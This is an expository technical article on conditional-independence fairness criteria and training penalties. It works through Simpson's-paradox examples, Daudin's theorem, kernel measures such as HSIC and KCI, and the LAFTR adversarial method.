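# Conditional independence regularizers for gradient-based fair learning

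## Fairness given a third variable, and why it is hard to train for

Fair machine learning is the study of how to measure and limit differences in the way a model treats groups of people. These models sort people such as loan applicants, job candidates, students or defendants, and the groups are usually ones that the law protects, such as the sexes or ethnic groups. Much of the field consists of probabilistic definitions of fairness and methods for making a model satisfy them. One such method is a conditional independence regularizer, a term that a designer adds to the quantity that training minimizes. The term grows when the model's output depends on a person's group even among people who are alike in some respect that the designer accepts as relevant, such as applicants to the same university department or borrowers with the same income.

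### Three definitions and their gaps

Xu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness*, describe each person in a dataset by a sensitive attribute S (sex or race, for instance), a set of features X and an outcome Y. The model computes a prediction Ŷ of that outcome. In the simplest setting S, Y and Ŷ take only the values 0 and 1, with S = 1 for the privileged group and Y = 1 for the favourable outcome. One feature, or a handful of them, has a special role. This is F, the conditioning variable: the respect in which people must be alike before a comparison between groups counts. (Xu and colleagues call it the fair variable; other authors write of legitimate features or explanatory attributes.)

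Demographic parity requires Ŷ ⊥ S, read "Ŷ is independent of S": knowing a person's group tells nothing about the prediction. With two groups, the natural measure of a violation is the difference between their rates of favourable predictions,

$$\Delta DP = \left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0)\right|.$$

Equalized odds requires Ŷ ⊥ S | Y, which is independence among people with the same true outcome. A lender meets it by approving equal shares of men and women among those who would repay, and again equal shares among those who would default. Conditional parity, or conditional fairness, requires Ŷ ⊥ S | F, and its gap averages the difference between the groups over the levels of F:

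$$\Delta CF = \sum_{f} P(F=f)\,\left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1, F=f) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0, F=f)\right|.$$

For a continuous F an integral replaces the sum. The other two criteria are special cases. If the designer accepts no feature as relevant, F is empty, everyone falls into a single level, and ΔCF is just ΔDP. If Y takes the place of F, the sum has two terms, the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates, each weighted by how common the outcome is:

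$$\Delta EO = \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} P(Y=y)\,\left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0, Y=y)\right|.$$

Each of these numbers is zero exactly when the matching independence holds, so a penalty that works for any F works for all three criteria.

A classifier usually cannot satisfy all the fairness criteria at once. Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict when the groups differ in their base rate, the share p of a group whose true outcome is favourable. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) show this in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. Under equalized odds, both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), so a group with base rate p receives favourable predictions at the rate p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR. The rates for two groups with base rates p₀ and p₁ therefore differ by (p₀ − p₁)(TPR − FPR). This difference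 is zero only if the base rates are equal or the classifier approves good and bad risks at the same rate. In their invented mortgage example, a third of experienced workers and a tenth of young workers repay on time. A model with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30% for both groups selects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones.

Equalized odds also requires trustworthy values of Y. Repayment records can provide them, but past hiring decisions often cannot, because the people who made them may have discriminated.

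### Overall rates mislead in both directions

The standard example of why anyone would want a conditioning variable comes from the University of California, Berkeley. In the autumn of 1973 its graduate division admitted about 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants. As Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) recount in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, the statistician Peter Bickel and two co-authors then compared the sexes department by department and found no significant difference. Women had applied more often to departments that turned most people away. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments:

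| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Here ΔDP is 15 points. With department as the conditioning variable, ΔCF is 6.4 points, and nearly two thirds of that is due to department A, which admitted women at the higher rate. Because ΔCF takes absolute values, it measures the size of a gap but not which sex the gap favours. Freedman and colleagues keep the signs. When they give both sexes the same mix of departments, the men's admission rate is 39% and the women's 43%. But as Bhadane and colleagues point out, signed gaps can average to zero if one department favours men and another favours women.

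The opposite error is just as easy to construct. Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, imagine a lender with these approval rates:

| Income level | Men approved | Women approved | Share of male applicants | Share of female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
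| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Overall | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The men's overall rate is 0.1 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 50%. The women's is 0.6 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 20, also 50%, so ΔDP is zero. Yet at every income level a man is 20 points more likely than a woman to get the loan, so ΔCF is 20 points however the applicants are distributed across the levels. The women's higher incomes exactly offset the lender's preference for men in the overall rates. If people at the same income level are equally good risks, the lender is discriminating against women even though it satisfies demographic parity perfectly.

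### Who chooses F

*Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) argued early on for conditioning, because part of a difference between groups may have an acceptable explanation, and removing that part too discriminates in reverse. In a standard census dataset used in the paper, women earn less than men on average but also work fewer hours, 36.4 a week against 42.4. A model that equalized average pay would give men less than women for the same hours.

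Žliobaitė and colleagues separate the two parts of a gap using a fictitious university. Of 1,000 women, 800 apply to medicine and 200 to computer science; of 1,000 men, 200 apply to medicine and 800 to computer science. Medicine admits 15% of the women and 25% of the men, and computer science admits 35% of the women and 45% of the men. Overall, 19% of women and 41% of men get in, a gap of 22 points. To find how much of this gap the choice of programme explains, they suppose that each programme had admitted both sexes at the average of its two rates, 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. Then 36% of men and 24% of women would have got in, so 12 of the 22 points are explainable. They call the other 10 points bad discrimination. In this example those 10 points equal ΔCF, since each programme favours men by 10 points.

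*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to the courts. Its example of conditional parity is a rule that detains equal proportions of black and white defendants who have the same number of prior convictions.

The data do not determine which F is right. Žliobaitė and colleagues write that there is in general "no objective truth" about which attribute should explain a difference, and they leave the choice to the law or to domain experts. In their view, working hours may justify a difference in pay, but being a husband or a wife may not, because it is so close in meaning to gender. Ghassemi and colleagues leave the choice to the user, and Xu and colleagues leave it to decision-makers or inspectors. The choice can change whether a system appears fair. The lender in the loan table is perfectly fair with no conditioning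 variable, but has a 20-point gap after conditioning on income. Admissions across Berkeley's six departments favour men by 15 points with no conditioning variable, but lean slightly towards women after conditioning on department.

Almost any predictor can satisfy conditional parity if F is chosen generously enough. A prediction that is a function of F alone always satisfies it, because S adds no information about the prediction once F is known. A bank that decides by postcode alone and names postcode as its conditioning variable gets a ΔCF of zero, though in a segregated city it may be sorting applicants by race. For this reason, the survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes conditional parity as a possible "tool to game the system".

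Even an honest choice of F can cause problems, because F may itself be a product of discrimination. Prior convictions, the legitimate factor in the example from the courts, illustrate this. Žliobaitė and colleagues describe a lawsuit that a large consultancy lost after using criminal records to screen job applicants. The records correlated with race, and the court found convictions irrelevant to the screening. So the same variable can be legitimate in one setting and not in another. Corbett-Davies and colleagues concede that such factors nearly always correlate with race to some degree, and that conditional parity, unlike the other criteria they study, need not reduce racial disparities. The method of Žliobaitė and colleagues also makes a strong assumption about most historical data, which is that they contain no redlining (discrimination through a proxy such as a postcode).

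*Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of the fictional characters that language models invent, makes a similar point about occupational statistics. The make-up of a workforce results from schooling, barriers to entry and promotion, personnel practices and discrimination, and we cannot tell from the observed shares which of these causes are morally decisive. Job title, salary and seniority are natural candidates for F, but they result from the same processes. A regularizer enforces independence given whatever F it receives, so if F reflects discrimination, the model can reproduce it even when the penalty is zero.

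The statistician William Kruskal raised a causal objection to Bickel about the Berkeley case. He argued that comparing men and women within departments is misleading if an unrecorded factor influences both where people apply and whether they get in. For example, if women applied to engineering only when they were exceptionally well prepared, equal admission rates within engineering would mean that the committee held women to a higher standard. Bhadane and colleagues show that without such a hidden common cause, several causal definitions of fairness all reduce to testing whether admission is independent of sex given department. When they allow for one, they need a different test. Xu and colleagues count it as an advantage that conditional fairness requires no causal model. Computing the gap does not require one, but interpreting ΔCF = 0 as "no discrimination" does require causal assumptions.

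### From a definition to a penalty

Suppose, then, that someone has settled on an F. A neural network learns by gradient descent: at each step it makes predictions for a mini-batch of perhaps a few hundred examples, a loss function scores them, and the training algorithm shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Fairness enters as a second term in that loss. Xu and colleagues write the problem as

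$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{pred}}(\hat{Y}, Y) + \lambda \, L_{\text{fair}}(\hat{Y}, S, F),$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters and λ sets the exchange rate. A large λ buys fairness with accuracy, a small one the reverse.

Conditional parity can make decisions worse. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the detention rule with the best balance of crimes prevented against the costs of detention applies one risk threshold to everyone, while the best rule under conditional parity needs thresholds that vary with both the group and the legitimate factors. One can avoid the penalty by predicting from F alone. Ghassemi and colleagues tried this on four real datasets and got full conditional parity but much worse predictions.

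Many methods apply the penalty to an intermediate representation instead of to Ŷ. An encoder network maps the input to a vector Z, and a second network computes Ŷ from Z alone. If Z ⊥ S | F, then any prediction computed from Z alone is also independent of S given F.

The obvious penalty is ΔCF. A designer replaces the yes-or-no predictions with predicted probabilities, so that the averages change smoothly with the parameters, and adds up the gaps across the levels of F. Xu and colleagues accept this when F is categorical, and it should work well enough with three income levels and plenty of data.

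This approach breaks down as the number of levels grows, because each gap requires people from both groups at the same level of F in the same mini-batch. With a batch of 256 and 100 levels, a level receives two or three examples on average, and many levels will contain only one of the groups, or nobody. The gaps at those levels are undefined, so the program has to skip them. F can easily have more than 100 levels, since three conditioning variables with ten values each make 1,000 combinations.

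Even when a level contains both groups and the true difference between them is zero, the absolute difference between their noisy averages is positive on average. If a lender tosses a fair coin for every applicant, neither sex has an advantage, but a level with fifty men and fifty women will still show an average gap in approval rates of about 8 percentage points. With five of each, the average gap is about 25 points, and with one of each it is 50. The effect in training is milder because predicted probabilities usually vary less than coin tosses. Gradient descent still adjusts the model to reduce these chance differences between people in the same batch, exactly as it would to reduce real unfairness.

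Splitting the training set by F and applying an existing demographic parity method to each part does not help much. Xu and colleagues note that this requires a separate model for every level of F, each trained on little data and therefore prone to overfitting. It is impossible when F is continuous, since hardly any two people share a value. Sorting incomes into bands makes a comparison possible again, but it changes the fairness criterion. Men may still earn more than women within a wide band, so a lender who considered only income would show a gap between them and be penalized for it.

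Statisticians can test conditional independence without dividing the data into cells, but the results of these tests are hard to use as training penalties. A test computes a statistic from the sample and then, often by randomization, a p-value, which is the probability of a statistic at least that large if independence held. The tester rejects independence if the p-value falls below a threshold such as 0.05. Gradient descent can't use this decision because a tiny change to one parameter almost never moves the p-value across the threshold, so the derivative is zero nearly everywhere. A p-value computed by counting random reshufflings also changes only in jumps. In addition, a p-value depends on both the size of the dependence and the amount of data. A gap of one point among a million applicants is overwhelming evidence against independence, while a gap of 20 points among twenty applicants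 is hardly any evidence, even though the second gap matters far more for training.

A penalty must be a number that can be estimated from a batch, equals zero when independence holds, and falls smoothly as the parameters move toward independence. It doesn't need a threshold or a known distribution under independence. The testing literature can offer the theorem behind a test statistic, which restates Z ⊥ S | F as a condition on averages over the whole dataset, so the data don't have to be divided into cells. Xu and colleagues built their regularizer, DCFR, this way, starting from a theorem that Daudin published in 1980.

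## Equivalent conditions taken from conditional independence testing

By definition, Z ⊥ S | F means that the joint distribution of the representation and the sensitive attribute factorizes at every value of F:

$$P(Z,S\mid F)=P(Z\mid F)\,P(S\mid F).$$

The most obvious penalty is a distance between the two sides, but computing it requires estimating both distributions from samples. Z may have dozens of dimensions, which makes its density hard to estimate even without conditioning, and each estimate is soon out of date because the encoder changes at every training step. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, point out that when F is continuous, any method must also assume that the conditional distribution changes smoothly with F, so that it can use data from people with nearby values.

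### Daudin's theorem

The statistician J. J. Daudin worked with averages of functions instead of densities. Take any test function g of Z and F and any test function h of S and F, both with finite mean square. Then Z ⊥ S | F holds exactly when, for every such pair and almost every value of F,

$$E[g(Z,F)\,h(S,F)\mid F]=E[g(Z,F)\mid F]\;E[h(S,F)\mid F].$$

This equation is equivalent to the factorization, which we can recover by choosing functions that equal 1 when some event happens and 0 otherwise. But there is still a separate equation for each value of F.

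Daudin's 1980 theorem removes that difficulty. Call a function centred given F if its average is zero at every value of F. The theorem says that Z ⊥ S | F if and only if

$$E[g(Z,F)\,h(S,F)]=0\quad\text{for all } g \text{ and } h \text{ centred given } F.$$

The expectation is now a single average over the whole population.

The proof is short. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, give it in full. If independence holds, the average of gh at any value of F is the product of two zeros. For the other direction, start with arbitrary g and h and subtract their conditional means. The average product of what remains is

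$$E\big[\,E[gh\mid F]-E[g\mid F]\,E[h\mid F]\,\big],$$

which is the conditional covariance of g and h, averaged over F. The condition makes this average zero. Positive and negative covariances might simply have cancelled, but g may depend on F, so one can multiply it by a function that equals 1 on some set of F values and 0 elsewhere. The covariance therefore averages to zero over every set of F values, and that is possible only if it is zero almost everywhere.

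### Why centring one side is enough

For training, the two-sided condition has an expensive ingredient. Centring g requires E[g(Z,F) | F], and since Z changes with every update, somebody would have to regress g on F again for every mini-batch. Daudin also gave two weaker-looking conditions that turn out to be equivalent. In one, only h is centred and g is any function of Z and F. In the other, g does not involve F at all:

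$$E[g(Z)\,h(S,F)]=0\quad\text{for all } g \text{, and all } h \text{ centred given } F.$$

To see why g needs no centring, split it into its conditional mean m(F) = E[g | F] and a remainder. The remainder is centred, so the theorem already covers it. The conditional mean contributes nothing, because

$$E[m(F)\,h(S,F)]=E\big[m(F)\,E[h(S,F)\mid F]\big]=0.$$

The function g does not need to depend on F, because sums of products a(Z)b(F) can approximate any function of Z and F, and in each product b(F) can be grouped with h(S,F) instead. The new function b(F)h(S,F) is still centred, because its mean given F is b(F) times the mean of h given F, which is zero. Testing functions of Z alone against every centred h therefore covers every function g of Z and F.

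The only regression left is that of h on F. It involves only S and F, which are fixed columns of the dataset, so a designer can run it once before training the network, as Pogodin and colleagues note. When S is binary, the designer only has to estimate P(S=1 | F), because every centred h has the form b(F)(S − P(S=1 | F)).

The loan table from the previous section shows the condition at work. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply. Then 35% of applicants have a high income and one in seven of these is a man, 30% have a medium income and half are men, and 35% have a low income and six in seven are men. Let S = 1 for men, let g(Z) be 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and take b(F) = 1. At each income level the average of g(Z)(S − P(S=1 | F)) is the 20-point gap times the share of men times the share of women, so overall

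$$0.2\left(0.35\cdot\tfrac17\cdot\tfrac67+0.30\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+0.35\cdot\tfrac67\cdot\tfrac17\right)\approx 0.032.$$

The ordinary covariance between approval and sex is zero because the lender approves half of the men and half of the women. Subtracting the share of men at each income level from the sex indicator is enough to reveal the preference, without adjusting the approvals.

*Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument above to estimated regressions. If h is correctly centred, subtracting any function of F from g leaves the population value unchanged, but the choice of function matters when the centring of h is slightly off. For example, a fair lender might approve 70% of high-income applicants of either sex, while the estimated male share at that income level is five percentage points too high. The one-sided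 average is then −0.35 × 0.7 × 0.05, or about −0.012, instead of zero. If an estimated approval rate that is also five points too high is subtracted as well, the average falls to 0.35 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.0009, because the two errors multiply. Centring only one side avoids a regression on every batch, but it makes the accuracy of the remaining regression much more important.

### A weight on F

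He and colleagues derive a version in which every function has a single argument. Z ⊥ S | F if and only if

$$E_F\Big[w(F)\;E\big[(g(Z)-E[g(Z)\mid F])\,(h(S)-E[h(S)\mid F])\;\big|\;F\big]\Big]=0$$

for all square-integrable g, h and w. The inner expectation is the conditional covariance of g(Z) and h(S) at one value of F, and w(F) decides how much that value counts. In Daudin's conditions the test functions could themselves depend on F; here w does that work alone. The proof again uses functions that equal 1 on a set of F values and 0 elsewhere, this time as choices of w.

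With the lender, setting w to 1 for high incomes and 0 otherwise isolates what happens among the well paid. Setting w to 1 everywhere gives the plain average, in which gaps of opposite sign cancel. A free choice of w prevents this, just as the absolute values in ΔCF do. If w(f) may take any value between −1 and 1, the largest possible value of the weighted sum of signed gaps,

$$\sum_f P(F=f)\,w(f)\,\big[P(\hat Y=1\mid S=1,F=f)-P(\hat Y=1\mid S=0,F=f)\big],$$

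is exactly ΔCF. The best w is +1 where the gap favours the privileged group and −1 where it favours the other.

### Kernels, HSIC and KCI

It is impossible to check every g, h and w. One option is to train a second network, an adversary, to search for the worst test function. The other is to use a kernel, a function k(a, a′) that measures how similar two values are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖a − a′‖²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ sets how close two values must be to count as similar. Every kernel has a feature map φ, a possibly infinite list of functions of a, such that k(a, a′) is the inner product of φ(a) and φ(a′). A program can therefore add up results over the whole list of test functions by computing similarities between pairs of data points, without writing out the list.

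The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Arthur Gretton and co-authors introduced in 2005, applies this to plain independence, with no conditioning variable. It takes the covariance between every feature of A and every feature of B, squares them and adds them up. The estimate from n data points is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}(A,B)=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K_A H K_B H),$$

where K_A and K_B are the tables of pairwise similarities and H is a matrix that subtracts row and column averages. HSIC is large when people who are similar in A also tend to be similar in B. With Gaussian kernels its population value is zero exactly when A and B are independent. In the simplest case, two yes-or-no variables and a kernel that equals 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise, HSIC is just four times the squared covariance.

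In 2011, Kun Zhang and co-authors developed the conditional counterpart, the kernel-based conditional independence test (KCI). The form that He and colleagues use is as follows.

1. Choose kernels for Z, S and F. The first two supply the features φ(Z) and φ(S).
2. Regress both sets of features on F. Kernel ridge regression estimates the average features of people with F = f by a weighted combination of the features in a training sample, with weights that depend on how similar each person's F is to f.
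3. Subtract these estimates from each person's actual features. Call the residual features of person i r_Z,i and r_S,i.
4. For every pair of people i and j, multiply the inner product of their Z residuals, the inner product of their S residuals, and the similarity of their values of F.
5. Average over all pairs:

$$\mathrm{KCI}_n=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k_F(f_i,f_j)\,\langle r_{Z,i},r_{Z,j}\rangle\,\langle r_{S,i},r_{S,j}\rangle.$$

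Let C(f) be the table of covariances between the features of Z and those of S at F = f. If the regressions are exact, KCI is the average of k_F(F, F′)⟨C(F), C(F′)⟩ over two independently drawn values of F. The kernel on F therefore has the same role as w. A pair contributes negatively if C(F) and C(F′) point in opposite directions, but any pair with very different values of F contributes almost nothing. With Gaussian kernels for all three variables, KCI is zero exactly when Z ⊥ S | F.

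KCI_n changes smoothly with Z, so gradient descent could use it as a penalty without modification. Step 2 takes the most compute, because the regression of φ(Z) on F must be refit whenever the encoder changes. CIRCE, a later kernel penalty, drops that regression.

Zhang and co-authors' original version also regressed features of F on F itself. Pogodin and colleagues explain in the 2024 paper that this regression is ill-posed with a rich kernel. The estimate is good where data are dense but heavily biased in the tails. With a Gaussian kernel the step is also unnecessary, because F determines its features, and later versions leave it out.

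The choice of k_F matters more than earlier work assumed. He and colleagues show this with a made-up problem in which F is standard normal and two variables A and B are each a function of F plus noise. Both noises have variance 1, and the correlation between them is sin(F), so it is positive on one side of zero and negative on the other. With exact regressions and linear kernels on A and B, the population KCI is

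$$\tfrac12 e^{-1}\sqrt{\frac{\ell^2}{\ell^2+2}}\left(e^{2/(\ell^2+2)}-1\right),$$

where ℓ is the length scale of the kernel on F. This comes to about 0.10 for ℓ = 1, 0.022 for ℓ = 0.1 and 0.004 for ℓ = 10. A very wide kernel averages the positive and negative correlations together, and with a very narrow one almost no two people count as similar. Earlier papers had reused for k_F a kernel that they had tuned for the regressions. But the length scale that best predicts A from F need not have anything to do with the scale on which the dependence varies. In a fairness penalty, a kernel that is too wide would barely register a model that favours men at one income and women at a slightly higher one.

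### Conditions that only look equivalent

Simpler measures than KCI are tempting, since most of its cost comes from the features. One candidate is the generalised covariance measure (GCM), which Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proposed in 2020, in the same paper that proves a well-known impossibility theorem about conditional independence tests. It regresses A on F and B on F, multiplies the two residuals for each person, averages the products over everybody and divides by an estimate of the standard error. The population quantity behind it is

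$$E\big[(A-E[A\mid F])\,(B-E[B\mid F])\big].$$

He et al. show that GCM is nearly a special case of KCI, with linear kernels on A and B and a constant kernel on F. In their theorem, this corresponds to fixing g(A) = A, h(B) = B and w(F) = 1.

Conditional independence makes the GCM quantity zero, but the quantity can also be zero when conditional independence fails. Let F be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let ε be noise with mean 0 and variance 1 that is independent of F, and set A = ε and B = Fε. F and A together determine B exactly, so A and B are dependent given F. Both conditional means are zero, so the residuals are A and B themselves, and their product Fε² has mean E[F]·E[ε²] = 0. Weighting the product by w(F) = F gives a mean of E[F²ε²] = 1. KCI with linear kernels on A and B and a Gaussian kernel of length scale 1 on F is also nonzero, at (1 − e⁻²)/2, or about 0.43.

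An equivalent case in fairness is a university with two departments of the same size and sex mix. One admits 60% of men and 40% of women, and the other does the reverse. ΔCF is 20 points, but a GCM penalty on the admission decisions would be zero.

Christoph Scheidegger and co-authors added a weight w in 2022. One of their schemes learns to predict the sign of the product of the residuals from F and uses the predicted sign as w. If the sign is predicted perfectly, the measure becomes an average of absolute conditional covariances, so positive and negative covariances no longer cancel. A value of zero then implies conditional independence when the model's prediction and the sensitive attribute are both binary, because two binary variables with zero covariance are independent, but it does not for a general representation. For example, if A is standard normal, B = A² and F is irrelevant, the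 covariance is E[A³] = 0 under any weighting. Detecting this dependence requires a nonlinear test function, such as g(A) = A².

That suggests keeping the simple regressions but replacing the covariance with HSIC. One regresses A and B on F and tests whether the ordinary residuals are independent of each other. This fails too, and can do so even for a perfectly fair model. Let A = Fε₁ and B = Fε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are standard normal and independent of each other and of F. Given F, A and B are independent. Their conditional means are again zero, so the residuals are A and B themselves, which share the scale |F|. If F is 1 or 3 with equal probability, a large residual in A means F is probably 3, which makes a large residual in B more likely. The covariance of A² and B² is the variance of F², which is 16, so the residuals are dependent and HSIC with a Gaussian kernel is positive. A penalty based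 on it would push the model to remove a conditional dependence that does not exist.

KCI gets this case right because it computes features before regressing them on F. One feature that it effectively centres is A², whose conditional mean given F is F². Given F, the residuals A² − F² and B² − F² are independent with mean zero, so their average product is zero. The shortcut regresses before computing features, so HSIC centres A² at its overall average of 5 for every value of F, and the differences in scale across values of F remain.

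Residual HSIC can also err in the other direction. Go back to A = ε and B = Fε, and let ε be a fair coin toss, +1 or −1. Then A and B are independent as long as F is unknown, since B is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever A is. The residuals are independent, HSIC is zero, and yet A and F together determine B. (If ε is normal instead, A and B always have the same absolute value, and HSIC does pick up the dependence.)

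Behnam and Wang (2026) use this kind of residual HSIC as a training penalty in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, and write that regression residuals give "a consistent test for conditional independence". The lemma behind this claim is correct, but it assumes that A and B are each a function of F plus noise, and that the two noise terms are jointly independent of F. Both counterexamples violate this assumption. In A = Fε₁ and B = Fε₂, the size of the noise depends on F, and in A = ε and B = Fε, the relation between the two noise terms depends on F. Their theorem on which invariances a representation can achieve relies on the lemma but doesn't list this assumption among its conditions, although an appendix states it.

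The same appendix applies the method to fairness criteria, including equalized odds, where the assumption is much harder to meet than it sounds. If S is binary, its residual S − P(S=1 | F) can take only two values at each F, and both depend on P(S=1 | F). The residual is therefore independent of F only if P(S=1 | F) is the same for every F, which means that S is independent of F. In that case, conditional parity already implies demographic parity. For equalized odds, Y takes the place of F, so the two groups would need equal base rates.

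Suppose the fair lender approves 70%, 50% and 30% of applicants with high, medium and low incomes, regardless of sex. Only a high-income applicant can have an approval residual of 0.3. One in seven high-income applicants is a man, so the sex residual for this group is 6/7 or −1/7, never 1/2. The two residuals are dependent because the possible values of both depend on income, so a residual HSIC penalty would be positive even though the lender's ΔCF is exactly zero.

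The measure may still be a useful heuristic. In Behnam and Wang's synthetic experiments, their method identified which of three causal structures generated the data in at least 95% of runs with 5,000 samples. But that task only requires the violation to be smaller for the right structure than for the wrong ones, while a fairness penalty has to reach zero where conditional independence holds.

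## LAFTR: an adversary whose success is the penalty

A designer can train an adversary to search for the worst test function and use the adversary's success as the penalty, instead of covering a whole class of test functions with a kernel. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) applied this idea to demographic parity. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) introduced LAFTR, which changes the adversary's loss and extends the method to equalized odds.

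### Opposing gradient steps

The model adds an adversary, which guesses S from Z, to the usual encoder and predictor. An optional decoder reconstructs X from Z, which keeps Z useful for tasks that the designer has not thought of yet. The combined loss is

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \beta L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda L_{\text{adv}},$$

where L_rec is the reconstruction error and L_adv is the adversary's score, which is high when it guesses S well. Without the first two terms the encoder could reach a perfect result by giving everybody the same Z.

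Training alternates between two steps:

1. With the adversary fixed, the encoder, predictor and decoder take a gradient step that lowers L.
2. With those three networks fixed, the adversary takes a gradient step that raises L_adv.

Madras and colleagues imagine a data owner who sells Z to outside vendors. Some vendors care only about accuracy, but others may want to discriminate, and the adversary represents the worst of them.

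### What the best score measures

The adversary h outputs a number between 0 and 1, its guess that S = 1. For demographic parity, LAFTR averages the absolute error |h(Z) − S| within each group separately and subtracts both averages from 1:

$$L_{DP}(h)=1-E[h(Z)\mid S=0]-E[1-h(Z)\mid S=1]=E[h(Z)\mid S=1]-E[h(Z)\mid S=0].$$

This is the group-normalized L1 loss. (L1 refers to the absolute errors.) An adversary that ignores Z scores 0 and one that is always right scores 1. If p₁ and p₀ are the densities of Z in the two groups, the score equals

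$$\int h(z)\,\big(p_1(z)-p_0(z)\big)\,dz,$$

so the best h is 1 wherever p₁ exceeds p₀ and 0 everywhere else. Its score is the total variation distance between the groups' representations, which is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event.

Averaging within groups matters when the groups differ in size, as they do in Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) uses a version in which 67.3% of the people are men, and 31.0% of men but only 11.3% of women earn more than $50,000. If Z is only this income category, men are about 85% of the high earners and 62% of the low earners, so a classifier that maximizes overall accuracy predicts "man" for everybody. It is right 67.3% of the time, the same as without Z. A group-normalized adversary predicts "man" only for high earners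 and scores 0.310 − 0.113, or about 0.20. Madras and colleagues make a similar argument, with invented data, against the log loss that Edwards and Storkey used.

LAFTR's main theorem takes only a few lines to prove. Let g be any yes-or-no classifier that uses only Z. If g favours the group with S = 1, use g itself as the adversary, and otherwise use 1 − g. Either way the score is exactly the ΔDP of g. The best adversary scores at least as well, so

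$$\max_h L_{DP}(h)\;\ge\;\Delta DP(g)\quad\text{for every } g.$$

If an encoder lowers the best possible score to 0.05, no vendor can build a classifier on Z with a gap of more than 5 percentage points, even on purpose.

For equalized odds, the adversary also receives Y, and its score is a sum over the two outcomes:

$$L_{EO}(h)=\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}}\Big(E[h(Z,y)\mid S=1,Y=y]-E[h(Z,y)\mid S=0,Y=y]\Big).$$

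Because h can follow a different rule for each y, the best score is the sum of two total variation distances, one among people with Y = 0 and one among people with Y = 1. By the same argument, this score is at least as large as the gap in false positive rates plus the gap in true positive rates. The ΔEO defined earlier weights those two gaps by how common each outcome is, so the best score is also an upper bound on ΔEO.

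The lender example from the first section shows why the extra input matters. An adversary given only the lender's decisions scores zero. If it is also given the applicant's income level, it can predict "man" for every approval and score 0.2 at each level.

Madras and colleagues point out that the best score of an adversary with access only to Ŷ (and to Y, for equalized odds) equals the gap, so training against it is the same as adding ΔDP or ΔEO to the loss. Giving the adversary access to Z extends the guarantee to future classifiers.

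### Differentiating a maximum

The penalty that the theorem calls for is a maximum over adversaries. Write θ for the encoder's parameters, φ for the adversary's, and V(θ) for the maximum of L_adv(θ, φ) over φ. The best φ changes with θ, so the chain rule gives two terms:

$$\frac{dV}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial\theta}(\theta,\varphi^*)+\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial\varphi}(\theta,\varphi^*)\,\frac{d\varphi^*}{d\theta}.$$

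At a smooth maximum the score is flat in φ, so the second term is zero. The encoder's gradient is therefore correct even with the best adversary held fixed, a result known as the envelope theorem. If the adversary is not at its maximum, the encoder's step follows the gradient of a different function.

That difference can be serious. Among the lender's high-income applicants, 80% of men and 60% of women get a loan. Let Z be the decision alone. The best adversary guesses "man" for every approval and scores 0.2. The encoder's steps lower the men's approval rate and raise the women's. If the adversary never changes, its score keeps falling below zero after the rates are equal, so the steps continue until 0% of men and 100% of women are approved. Z then reveals sex perfectly. An up-to-date adversary would have switched to guessing "woman" for approvals as soon as the women's rate was higher.

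Even with a perfect adversary, the penalty can be hard to minimize by gradient descent. In this example V is the absolute difference between two approval rates, and its slope is as steep at a gap of 0.1 points as at 20. Steps of a fixed size therefore jump back and forth across zero. Madras and colleagues concede that the L1 loss can be hard to optimize by gradients. If the two groups' representations do not overlap at all, the total variation distance is 1 and a small change to the encoder leaves it at 1, so the gradient is zero.

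Edwards and Storkey describe how this problem arises in practice, where the encoder gets weak gradients if the adversary is too competent and uninformative ones if it is incompetent. They consider it unrealistic to train the adversary to its optimum before every encoder step, so they update the adversary on one mini-batch and the other networks on the next. They also tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy rose above about 90% and pausing the encoder when that accuracy fell below about 60%, which sometimes helped. Madras and colleagues update the adversary once and the other networks once on each mini-batch of 64 examples.

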